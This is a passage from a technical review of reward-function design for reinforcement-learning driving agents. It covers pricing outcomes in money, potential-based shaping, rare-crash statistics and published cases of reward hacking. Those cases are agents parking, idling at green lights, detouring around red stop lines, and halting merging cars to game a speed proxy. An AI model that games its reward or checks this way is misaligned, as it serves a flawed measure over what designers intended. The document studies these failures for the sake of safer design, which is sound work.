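Most of the seven failing reward functions give reward for distance or speed as the car drives, so half a trip earns roughly half the reward of a full one. Passengers seldom consider half a trip half as good. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a progress term that rewards the share of the route covered at each step and adds up to 1 over a completed trip. A policy that always stops exactly halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half of its trips and never starts the other half. Knox and colleagues would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway to work.

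Rewarding only arrival separates the two policies, which then average 0 and 0.5. It also treats every other stopping place as equally useless, even though a passenger dropped a short walk from the destination has most of what they wanted. Knox and colleagues suspect that the worst place to stop is far from both the start and the destination, where the passenger can neither finish the journey easily nor go home. If so, the value of a trip falls at first and rises only later, and a term that rewards every metre equally doesn't match that pattern.

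The right shape also depends on the passenger's plans. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses much more from an incomplete trip than someone going for a snack. The car is unlikely to have this information, though passengers could choose to tell it that arriving matters a great deal. Otherwise the designer has to use a rough estimate.

### Pricing outcomes in money

Designers guess the weights partly because distance, time and collisions are measured in different units. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money. The reward for a drive would be the change it causes in expected net profit, added up over everyone it affects, from passengers to people on the pavement. Terms that are all in dollars can be added without weights. Reinforcement learning already uses money this way in stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no driving agent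 trained with such a reward.

Some outcomes, such as fuel and repairs, already have prices. For others, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay. Governments have long put a monetary value on risk to life. The value of a statistical life is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with 2025 as the base year. The figure for 2020, which Knox and colleagues cite, was $11.6 million. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) points out that people already weigh such risks privately when they choose jobs and products.

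The US government also puts a price on travel time. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets it as a percentage of hourly income and acknowledges that safety rules sometimes slow travel. A comparison by California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), lists the federal value for local personal travel as $21.80 an hour.

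At $21.80 an hour, a minute is worth about 36.3 cents. If a death is valued at $14.2 million, a reward built on these figures would favour a manoeuvre that saves one passenger a minute only if it added less than about a 1 in 39 million chance of killing someone. At the federal value for travel between cities, $28.20 an hour, the limit is about 1 in 30 million.

At the same prices, the published penalties for a crash are small. In Isele's reward, the penalty for a crash equals the penalty for 220 seconds of delay, which is worth about $1.33 of one passenger's time. In LeTS-Drive's, the penalty for a collision at average speed equals that for 39 minutes of delay, or about $14. Neither group intended its time penalty to put a value on anyone's time, and a crash in a simulator harms nobody.

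Choosing a reward penalty for breaking the law is much harder. Knox and colleagues consider using whatever penalty the law imposes, but legal penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and perhaps time in prison. Someone would also have to encode every region's laws and penalties. Legal penalties also leave out the harm to other people, some of which the collision term may already include.

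Pricing the law also turns it into a fee. Suppose a speeding fine is $200 and one offence in a thousand leads to a fine. Speeding then costs 20 cents on average, and the agent profits whenever it saves more than about 33 seconds, unless the added crash risk costs more than the difference. Many people think a driver should obey the speed limit even when breaking it would pay. A designer who agrees can make the penalty much larger than the fine, but then the number is a chosen weight again. (Formal rule systems avoid this by ranking outcomes instead of weighting them.)

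Passenger experience poses a different problem because nobody has settled what to measure. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes safely but later than the passenger would like, so that for a moment the passenger can't tell whether the driver has seen the hazard. The passenger is frightened, but a collision term doesn't capture this because there is no crash. Surveys after each ride would capture some of it, although people report their own experiences unreliably and may tire of being asked. Knox and colleagues suggest tracking whether passengers use the service again. That measures behaviour, but passengers may also return because the ride is cheap or they have no other way home.

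Adding up profit over everyone also hides who gains and who loses. In the example above, the passenger gains the minute, while the added risk may fall on a pedestrian who gains nothing and never agreed to it. The sum is the same whoever bears the risk. A company that counted only the costs it pays would also leave out any harm for which it isn't held liable.

Willingness to pay also depends on income. Suppose a ride company valued each passenger's time separately, and one passenger's minutes were worth ten times the federal average. Saving that passenger a minute would justify a 1 in 3.9 million chance of killing someone, ten times the risk allowed for an average passenger. Using the same value for every passenger avoids this, but that choice is based on the designer's judgement about fairness rather than on what passengers are willing to pay.

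## What can be proved about shaping, episode endings and rare crashes

Even if the reward valued every outcome correctly, designers would still want shaping rewards to speed up learning. Most shaping in published driving rewards could change which policy scores best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of shaping never changes which policy is best.

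### Shaping that cancels out

The designer first chooses a potential, written Φ, which is a function that gives each state a number. For driving, the number might rise as the car nears its destination. At every step the agent receives the true reward plus

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Any policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Apart from a condition on how episodes end, this holds for every fixed choice of Φ, even a silly one.

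The reason is that the potentials cancel over a drive. Without discounting, a drive through states A, B, C and D collects

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(D) − Φ(C)] = Φ(D) − Φ(A)

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for a drive of N steps:

shaped return = true return + γ^N × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

No action can change the first state, so subtracting its potential affects every policy equally. The potential of the last state drops out if the task never ends, because γ^N shrinks to zero, or if the designer sets that potential to zero. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a slide presentation of the theorem, that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For example, a policy whose return was three points below the best policy's is still three points below it after shaping.

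Klassen's slides also show what happens when the added rewards don't cancel. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions towards a goal. Each step loses 1 point, except the final step into the goal, which earns 100, so a direct ride from the first position returns 97. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each of the first three steps forward but deducts nothing for steps back. The direct ride now returns 106, but a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. Ten such detours on the way to the goal raise the return to 116, and more detours raise it further without limit. In potential form, a step back also loses the 3 added points, so the detour earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as two steps under the original reward.

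A car can do the same on a roundabout. Suppose the invented reward from the start of this report gave 0.1 points for each metre the car moved towards a distant destination and deducted nothing for each metre it moved away. A circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the car 40 metres closer on one half of each lap, which adds 4 points. At 10 metres per second the lap takes 12.6 seconds, during which the time and lane-centre terms deduct about 3.8 points, so each lap gains about 0.2 points. Under the best policy, the car would therefore circle until it had just enough time left to reach the destination, then drive there. Klassen quotes researchers whose simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because they had rewarded it for heading towards the goal and not penalised it for heading away.

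Ng and colleagues also proved a limited converse. If the designer knows nothing about the true reward or how actions change the state, only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Any other kind of shaping changes the best policy in at least one task, though not necessarily in the designer's own.

### What the theorem leaves open for neural networks

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and training a neural network may never produce one. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates already include the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess at how much reward each state leads to, and a perfect guess would make learning easy. In a grid where each step has a reward of −1 and moves succeed 80%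 of the time, a reasonable guess is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

A badly guessed potential doesn't change the best policy, but according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), it wastes exploration and slows learning. Two potentials that both preserve the best policy can therefore produce quite different driving policies if the network stops training well short of the optimum.

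The guarantee is also weaker when the designer changes the shaping during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews extensions of the theorem to potentials that vary over time, but finds limited guidance on how changing rewards interact with neural networks and replay. Replay means training again on stored experience, and the stored rewards may come from an older version of the shaping.

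### Terms that pay for every step in a state

Reward terms for lane-centring, speed-matching and distance-keeping usually don't have the potential form. They add or deduct points at every step according to the car's current state, so their total grows the longer the car stays in that state. Among the examples Knox and colleagues list, Toromanoff's reward deducts up to half a point per 0.1-second step for distance from the planned path, and Wang's gives more points the farther the car keeps from the nearest vehicle.

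Under the invented reward, the car loses a point if it gives a cyclist an extra metre of room for five seconds. If the penalty were potential-based, with Φ equal to −0.2 for each metre from the lane centre and no discounting, the car would lose 0.2 points as it moved out and regain them as it moved back. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* similarly compares two rewards for robot locomotion, one given at each step for how well the robot tracks a target and the other given only for improvement.

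Whether a missing deduction matters depends on the weights. Min's motorway reward gives 0.5 for overtaking and deducts nothing when the other car passes again, so in principle an agent could drop back and overtake repeatedly. But the reward also includes a speed term of (v − 40)/40 per step, with v in km/h. Over a track of fixed length, this term adds up to a fixed total minus one point for each step taken. If the simulator ran at 30 steps per second, the agent would lose 30 points for each second of delay, and the bonus would offset only a sixtieth of a second, far less time than dropping back takes.

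The potential form is suitable only for hints, because a penalty for something the designer wants to prevent, such as driving on the pavement, should not cancel. CARLA's original reward deducts 2 points when the car moves onto the pavement and gives them back when it returns to the road. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.1-second steps, the points given back after ten seconds are worth 0.73, which leaves a net penalty of about 1.27. The exact potential form would remove that remaining penalty too.

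### Progress that a crashed car keeps

Grześ shows how shaping can go wrong when a task has more than one ending. In his example, one ending has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ close to 1, the agent gets almost 1,000 points for the worthless ending and about 110 for the good one. The worthless ending scores higher whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a drive stops in, though that state can keep its usual potential in drives that continue through it.

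Every driving task with crashes has several endings, and many driving rewards pay for progress. The invented progress term equals the change in a potential of 0.1 per metre covered, provided that it also deducts for metres lost. A car that crashes halfway keeps the 50 points it has collected. Under Grześ's rule it would have to return them. A car that arrives would have to return its 100 points as well, so the designer would need a separate reward for arriving. With that reward set at 100, the three drives score as follows:

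| Drive | Original return | Progress repaid at the end, 100 for arriving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed trip | 70 | 70 |
| Crash halfway | 15 | −35 |
| Parked car | −40 | −40 |

The crash now scores 5 points above the parked car, down from 55. The time penalty causes the remaining gap. A collision penalty above 25 would correct the ranking, compared with 75 under the original reward.

This rule alone can't repair CARLA's original reward. That reward gives credit for distance but not for arriving, so an agent that lost its credit for progress at the end of the episode would have no reason to drive. Progress is most of the true reward in CARLA, and the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policies for the true reward the designer has written down.

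Time limits cause the same problem, since a drive can be in any state when time runs out. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode to speed up learning, and describes the resulting loss of the guarantee.

### When ending the drive saves points

A time penalty can make crashing score better than driving on, even when no broken-down lorry blocks the road. Suppose a car loses 0.1 points per step and 10 points for a crash, and 1,000 steps remain. Without discounting, driving on loses 100 points, so crashing at once scores 90 points better. A reward for arriving would have to exceed 90 points to make driving on the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for all future steps add up to at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points, so crashing at once scores almost exactly the same as driving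 on.

An agent never gains by crashing to save time if the collision penalty is larger than the most it could lose over the remaining steps. The two published rewards that rank the parked car above the crash both meet this condition. Isele's agent can lose at most 3 points to time in its longest episodes, and its collision penalty is 10. The LeTS-Drive agent can lose at most 240 points before the 120-second limit, counting both the time penalty and the penalty for accelerating or braking, and its collision penalty is at least 500.

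An agent can also avoid a large penalty by ending the episode with a smaller one. Wang's reward subtracts 50 points for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane, and either ends the episode. An agent about to hit another car therefore scores 49 points higher if it swerves out of its lane first. The episode ends there, so the simulation leaves out anything the agent would have hit outside the lane.

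With a positive reward per step, the agent may avoid finishing. If each step without an accident earns 0.1, a car that stands still for 1,000 steps collects 100 points, while one that arrives after 500 steps collects 50 plus any reward for arriving. The reward for arriving therefore has to exceed 50. Huegle's reward adds one point per step, but that task has no terminal state, so the bonus raises every policy's return equally. A second term subtracts the relative error in speed, so a stationary car's reward is zero.

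The shaping theorem explains the difference. With γ = 0.99, a constant potential of 10 produces a reward of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 at each ordinary step. On the final step the potential falls to zero and the agent loses 10 points, which cancels what it would have saved by ending the drive early. It also loses 10 points on arrival, so this version of the time penalty gives it no reason to hurry. A designer who wants quick trips has to include time in the true reward and set the crash penalty accordingly.

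How a time limit affects learning depends on the algorithm. Knox and colleagues suspect that most limits exist only to keep training manageable, and that the agents are correct in not treating running out of time as a terminal state. In LeTS-Drive, drives that reached the limit contributed nothing to the value estimates, which made them somewhat optimistic. The returns calculated for parked cars therefore describe the reward formulas better than they describe the agents' training.

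### How far ahead the agent counts a crash

With a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.1-second steps, a crash 30 seconds ahead is 300 steps away. Since 0.99^300 is 0.049, the agent counts only about 5% of the penalty. Discounting applies per step or per decision, so the same factor can mean very different things in different papers. The following figures use the settings that Knox and colleagues collected and assume that Isele's agent makes a decision at every step:

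| First author | Discount factor | Time per step or decision | Share of the penalty counted 30 s ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang | 0.9 | 0.1 s | practically 0 |
| Toromanoff | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 5% |
| Isele | 0.99 | 0.2 s | 22% |
| Chen | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 47% |
| Wang | 0.99 | 1 s on average | 74% |
| Cai | 1 | 0.1 s | 100% |

Discounting hardly matters for a collision that the driver can still avoid two seconds beforehand, because Toromanoff's agent is trained with a discount factor that keeps 82% of the penalty over that interval. It matters more for early choices, such as changing lanes well before a merge. Potential-based shaping doesn't help with these, because it preserves the best policy for the chosen discount factor, and that factor may already give too little weight to a crash half a minute away.

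### Crashes too rare to learn from

A large, undiscounted penalty creates a statistical problem once the agent drives well. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers an agent learning to overtake. A drive with a crash returns −r, and any other drive returns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre went. If the policy crashes with probability p, crashes lower its average return by about p × r. When p × r is tiny, a reckless policy can score higher by completing more manoeuvres. The penalty must therefore be at least of the order of 1/p, and the paper recommends one much larger than that. The same rule explains why Isele's reward would need a penalty of about 180,000.

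Such a penalty makes the return extremely noisy. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is roughly p × r². With r = 1/p, that comes to 1/p. For a crash probability of one in a million:

- Penalty: 1,000,000 points
- Effect on the average return: 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 point
- Variance: 0.000001 × 1,000,000² = 1,000,000
- Standard deviation: 1,000 points

The algorithm has to detect an effect of one point in returns with a standard deviation of 1,000. Averaging n drives reduces the standard error to 1,000/√n, so a standard error of 0.1 points requires 100 million drives. Without crashes, 100 drives would be enough. In the merging task that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, an episode lasts about 25 seconds, so 100 million episodes amount to 79 years of driving. A thousand simulators running at ten times real speed could produce this in three days, but the policy changes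 during training, so the estimate has to be updated repeatedly.

A batch of 10,000 drives has only a 1% chance of containing a crash. In the other 99% of batches, reckless driving appears to carry no penalty. When a batch does contain a crash, the average return falls by 100 points, a hundred times the true effect. Dividing all rewards by a constant doesn't help, because it shrinks the effect as much as the noise. Researchers often reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem either, because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

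They also conclude that any algorithm that optimises the average return needs at least 1/p sampled drives. That is right for an agent that learns about crashes only by having them at their natural frequency, but a simulator can make crashes more frequent. Duchi, Tedrake and their co-authors estimate crash probabilities by importance sampling, which means generating dangerous traffic more often than it occurs and giving each result proportionally less weight. In an ideal case where crashes become 1,000 times as frequent and each counts for a thousandth, the variance in the example falls from 1,000,000 to about 1,000. They use the method to test a finished driving system. During training, the dangerous situations change as the agent learns, so the simulator would have to keep finding new ones. A neural network might also learn from near misses, which the variance formula leaves out because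 it uses only the total return of each drive.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead handle crash prevention outside the reward. A learned policy chooses a target speed, a position on the road and which cars to give way to. A separate planner that isn't learned turns these choices into a path for the next second and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position. Because longer episodes also add noise, the researchers break each decision into smaller ones. The agent can learn some of these from episodes of 20 to 30 steps, rather than the 250 steps of the full task.

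They tried this on a simulated junction where cars from both sides have to cross into each other's lanes. They used proprietary software and some proprietary data, did not compare the method with another, and call the result a demonstration. The planner's safety guarantee depends on its predictions. If another driver brakes or swerves unexpectedly, a path that satisfied every constraint can still end in a collision.

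## Bad driving that earned high reward in training

Calculations and proofs can show that a reward function favours bad driving, but not that an agent will learn to drive that way. In the following cases agents did, almost always in simulation. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward function.

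Bad driving can also result from poor training rather than a flawed reward function. To help tell the two causes apart, Knox and colleagues suggest the comparison described earlier, in which the researcher changes a bad drive only enough to remove the bad habit. If the original scores higher than the corrected version, the reward function probably has a loophole.

The test compares only two drives, so it can't show that the bad habit is part of the best possible policy. The habit may be a true optimum, meaning no other driving earns more reward, or only a local optimum. Or it may earn reward only because a simulator fault lets the car do something a real car can't.

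### Standing still

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, compared their own reward for CARLA with fourteen others. Two agents trained with only a collision penalty averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered 4.7 and 14.8 metres per episode, and had a success rate of zero.

When a reward consists only of penalties, the highest possible return is zero, and a parked car gets it as long as nothing drives into it. A faultless trip also returns zero, so standing still is as optimal as driving well. Early in training, the agent crashes when it drives, so the quickest way to reduce its penalties is to slow down.

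In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) make the same point about an earlier reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. They argue that the agent learned to drive only because its designers also trained it to imitate people, and because replayed traffic would hit a stationary car. The Waymax agents, which had a similar reward, drove farther than the human drivers. When two policies earn the same reward, the surrounding traffic and the details of training determine which one the agent learns.

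A reader could easily see the fault from the average speeds, but not from the crash figures alone. The two agents' mean collision speeds were 0.24 and 0.10 km/h, compared with 2.07 km/h for an agent that averaged 21.4 km/h.

The usual fix is to reward movement. LORD, one of the fourteen methods, uses a model trained on images and text to penalise undesired situations, and its agent averaged 0.17 km/h. LORD-Speed, which judging by its name adds a reward for speed, averaged 18.9 km/h and reached its destination without a collision in 67% of episodes. Its mean collision speed was 2.80 km/h, compared with 0.02 km/h for LORD.

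An agent can drive very slowly even when its reward includes a term for movement. Another agent, ASAP-RL, received reward for progress and overtaking, yet averaged 1.25 km/h and never succeeded. Wasif and colleagues describe its driving as aggressive, which is hard to reconcile with that speed. All the agents used DriveMind's network and training settings, which may have suited some rewards poorly.

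### Waiting at a green light

Roach is a CARLA agent from 2021 whose reward many later researchers copied. One term of that reward compares the car's speed with a desired speed that hand-written rules calculate at every step. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward for as long as the light stays red.

Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach and found that it sometimes learned to stay stopped when the light turned green. CARLA's lights are red for a long time and green only briefly. A car that stays stopped loses a little reward during the green phase, then collects full reward through the next red one, with no risk of a collision.

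Suppose a light is red 90% of the time, and the car earns 1 point for each step at the desired speed, which is zero at a red light, and nothing for standing at a green one. A car that never moves averages 0.9 points per step, and a faultless driver earns 1. With Roach's discount factor of 0.99, the discounted totals are about 90 points for waiting and 100 for faultless driving. Because a crash ends the episode, a driver that crashes once every 890 steps on average also earns about 90, even without a collision penalty. Waiting therefore earns more than driving until the car averages more than about 890 steps between crashes.

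Jaeger and colleagues show an early model, after about two million training samples, stopped at a green light. They call this habit a local optimum, and it disappeared later in many training runs. A fully trained model still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 once past it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed to catch the next red light. It could also have slowed out of caution about a light that was about to change, and a single rendered approach isn't enough to tell which.

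The estimate above assumes an endless road. If the reward stops when the car arrives and arriving earns no bonus, a faultless driver with fewer than about 229 steps to go earns less than 90 points. Waiting then earns more than perfect driving, which makes the habit a true optimum.

Jaeger and colleagues repaired the fault by making the total reward finite. Their reward at each step is

R = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

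The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the reward while the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and deducts T = 1. The car earns 100 points for a whole route, however long the drive takes, and nothing while it waits. The formula has no time penalty, so only discounting discourages waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of 100 steps reduces the value of all later rewards to 37%.

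The most common failures of their final CARLA agent were missed motorway exits and crashes with cars that ran red lights. Waiting at green lights was not among them, although the agent also differed from Roach in its inputs and in the amount of training. (In a later comparison, the Roach reward left agents hardly driving at all.)

### Passing a red light in the oncoming lane

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to drive a real car. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy control many of the simulated vehicles, and reward conditioning, in which each vehicle gets randomly drawn reward weights that the policy receives as inputs.

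Their simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured stop line, and a car loses up to 1 point for touching the line while it is red. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction. When the researchers tested a policy in CARLA, it sometimes used the oncoming lane to drive around the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

They found this by inspecting 110 red-light violations by hand. About 16% were detours of this kind. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. CARLA counts that as a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction, but the training reward did not. CARLA's count of red-light violations would not have distinguished these cases from the detours.

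The published reward terms are detailed enough to apply the test of Knox and colleagues. The evaluation set the weights to their highest training values and used time steps of 0.1 seconds. With these settings, a car driving against the direction of the lane loses about 0.025 points per step, or 0.25 per second. A car that waits loses very little directly, but it reaches its waypoints later. Each waypoint earns 0.25 points, and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so over a fixed period the car loses roughly 0.05 points for each second it waits. Small rewards for speed and lane position change the totals slightly.

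| Choice at a red light | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| Drive straight over the stop line | 1.00 |
| Spend 1 second in the oncoming lane | 0.26 |
| Spend 2 seconds in the oncoming lane | 0.51 |
| Wait 5 seconds for green | 0.26 |
| Wait 10 seconds for green | 0.53 |

The detour earns more reward than driving over the line if it takes less than four seconds. But the minimally corrected drive waits, and whether the detour earns more than waiting depends on how long the light stays red. One second in the oncoming lane loses about as much reward as five seconds of waiting. In training, each colour lasted between half a second and ten seconds, so a quick detour would earn more than waiting at the longer red lights and less at the shorter ones.

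Whether the detour scores higher than waiting depends on several assumptions. If the simulator kept measuring the car against its original lane during the detour, one second in the oncoming lane would lose only as much reward as 1.7 seconds of waiting. With unlimited time and no discounting, the car would collect the same waypoints either way, and waiting would always score higher. The estimate also leaves out head-on collisions. A collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points and ends the drive, so the detour makes sense only when the oncoming lane is empty.

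Because the weights were random, half of the vehicles in training had a penalty for facing the wrong way that was at most a tenth of its evaluation value. These vehicles would gain from the detour at almost any red light. The policy could in principle tell the vehicles apart by their weights, but a habit that earned reward for so many of them may have carried over to the rest.

The detour therefore probably maximizes reward at long red lights when the road is clear, and results from imperfect training elsewhere. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with what Sisask and colleagues believe was a very similar traffic-light reward, ran very few red lights. The gap in the stop line allowed the detour but did not guarantee that training would produce it.

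To fix this, Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, but they haven't tested it. With a penalty of 1 point, the agent would lose about 1.5 points for a two-second detour, well more than it loses by waiting ten seconds. The penalty would have to exempt cars that entered legally before the light changed. Otherwise the agent would lose points for clearing the junction and might learn to stop inside it.

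### Keeping a car off the motorway

The detour in Tartu was unintended, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to find out when agents would exploit them. They trained each agent on a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants, and then scored the agent on the true reward.

In one of their experiments, cars from a slip road merge onto a busy motorway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the traffic, and the learned policy sets the acceleration of the remaining cars. The policy observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true reward favours short journey times and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces journey time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems like a similar measure.

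Policies with small neural networks merged the controlled cars onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly, while policies with larger networks stopped the cars before they could merge. The motorway traffic no longer had to brake for them, so the average speed rose. The average journey time also rose, because the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

Stopping a car can give a higher average speed than letting it merge, even when it makes the average journey longer. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and one more wants to join. If it merges, all 21 cars slow to 23 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road instead, the average speed is 20 × 25 / 21 = 23.8. The stopped car adds only a single zero to the average speed however long it waits, but its journey time keeps growing. Over one kilometre, merging gives every car a journey of about 43 seconds.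 If the stopped car waits five minutes and then drives its kilometre at 25 metres per second, the average journey takes about 54 seconds.

The larger networks scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true reward, so they were better at optimising the reward they were trained on. Stopping the cars maximises the proxy, or at least comes closer to doing so than merging does. The true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size rather than declining steadily, so a designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning.

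Pan and colleagues tried three other flawed rewards for traffic. Two of them, one that measured speed only near the merge and one that penalized lane changes too little, led to similar sudden drops. The third, which penalized acceleration too little, did not. In another test in the traffic simulator, they kept the network size fixed and let the policy choose its acceleration more precisely, and the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly the same.

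In this experiment the researchers noticed the fault easily because they could calculate the true reward. They also tested whether a program could detect it without that information, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small policy that a person had checked. One of the researchers had labelled seven of the 23 policies for the merging task as problematic. They measured how often each detector rated a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the three detectors achieved 53%, 55% and 71%.

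The detector that did best here compared how much the difference in actions varied over a drive. Averaging the difference worked much better on some of the other traffic tasks, reaching 89% on one, so no single detector was reliable. Seven out of 23 is not an estimate of how often such a reward goes wrong, because the labels depended on how a policy scored relative to the others and the researchers left out ambiguous cases.

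The obvious repair is to train on journey time itself. Pan and colleagues did not test a repair, and they were interested in situations where the true reward is hard to observe. They did find one warning sign that a designer could check for early. In the merging task, the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, so comparing them over a few dozen drives would have revealed the problem. In most of the environments they examined, the two rose and fell together even when agents exploited the proxy, so the same check would have missed the problem there.

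### Following a line the designer drew

Jaritz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to drive in a rally game and rewarded it for staying near the middle of the track. The agent stayed there even in bends, where a racing driver would use the whole width of the road because a wider curve allows a higher speed with the same grip. Knox and colleagues quote the designers' admission that their cars did not find the best line, partly because they always tried to stay in the centre.

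The lane-centre term in the invented reward would have the same effect. Suppose that cutting across a bend takes the car an average of two metres from the centre for three seconds and saves half a second. Leaving the centre loses 1.2 points, and the saved time gains 0.1. Holding the centre therefore earns the most reward, and the agent would keep doing it however long it trained. Removing the term, or phasing it out as the agent improves, would fix this. Jaritz and colleagues had added their lane-centre term as shaping, and it limited how well the finished agent could race.

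Roach has a more dangerous version of this fault. A route planner chooses a lane in advance, without accounting for traffic, and the episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from it, so the car has to change lanes wherever the route does. If another car occupies the target lane, the agent has to stop on a multi-lane road and wait, or it will hit the other car. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach frequently failed to stop and crashed.

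Stopping in the middle of a motorway may be optimal under this rule, since it keeps the episode going. The rule created the dangerous situation, but the crashes are harder to blame on the reward, because waiting for a gap would usually have scored better.

Changing the reward was not enough to fix this. Even when Jaeger and colleagues allowed the agent to leave the planned lane, it mostly kept following the route, which was still visible in its input image. They stopped this by drawing the route only inside junctions. They also gave the agent a wider view. With both changes, the benchmark's figure for collisions with vehicles fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but route completion fell from 94% to 63% because the agent took wrong turns. Training on far more data later recovered much of that loss.

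### Steering and cornering that only a simulator allows

A simulator that updates the car in discrete steps may let the steering jump from full left to full right in a single step, which a real steering mechanism can't do. Agents trained to race in such simulators have learned to make these jumps, and then swerved from side to side when researchers transferred them to physical model cars.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) designed a reward to prevent impossible steering reversals. Their agent earns 5T² points per step, where T is the throttle between 0 and 1. That term doesn't depend on steering, so under it alone an agent could use such reversals whenever they helped it keep the throttle open. The researchers therefore give −2 points instead for any step on which the steering goes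 from one extreme to the other. At full throttle, a step with a reversal earns 7 points less than an ordinary step.

The penalty applies only when the product of the previous and current steering values is exactly −1, which requires full lock in opposite directions on consecutive steps. Going from 99% left to 99% right gives −0.98 and isn't penalised, nor is going from full left to straight and then to full right. Sivashangaran and colleagues transferred their agents to one-tenth-scale cars and tested them at 1 metre per second, but reported no comparison with an agent trained without the penalty, so their results don't show how much it helped. Limiting how fast the simulated steering can turn would prevent instant reversals, including those just short of full lock.

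Sisask and colleagues took that approach to a different fault. Their early agents went around sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because cornering fast got them to the next waypoint sooner and the simulator didn't limit grip. The researchers added friction, with a coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 that varies by vehicle. On a bend with a radius of 10 metres, this limits a car to between about 30 and 41 km/h. A car that enters too fast now runs wide. The policy can't observe the coefficient, so it has to leave some margin.

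### Which cases become public

These cases are weak evidence of how common such faults are. Jaeger and colleagues were looking for weaknesses in a reward they wanted to replace, and Sisask and colleagues were trying to explain why their policy scored below Gigaflow. Researchers whose agent does well have less reason to watch recordings of its mistakes. Pan and colleagues had to build their own flawed rewards to study the problem systematically.

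Knox and colleagues suspect that tuning removes the worst loopholes before publication. If so, it probably works best on obvious faults, such as a car that never moves. A car that slows slightly before green lights is easier to miss because it still completes its route.

Tuning also corrects only the behavior that the tested agents happen to show. Several published rewards still ranked crashing above staying parked after their designers had tuned them. The merging experiment shows how such a flaw could surface later. A designer who tuned the reward with a small network would have seen cars merge normally, and could then have trained a larger network on the same reward without expecting it to stop the cars.

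## Experiments on collision penalties and over-cautious driving

A larger collision penalty would reduce many of the faults described so far. But a large penalty can also lead an unskilled agent to stay parked, as the earlier example with a penalty of 1,000 showed. Knox and colleagues point out that such an agent has correctly learned that it does not drive well enough to be on the road.

The invented reward illustrates how the effect of a collision penalty depends on how well the car drives. A completed trip earns 70 points, a crash halfway earns 35 before the penalty, and staying parked loses 40. The table gives the largest collision penalty at which driving still scores higher than parking.

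| Trips completed without a crash | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 87 |
| 50% | 185 |
| 90% | 1,065 |
| 99% | 10,965 |

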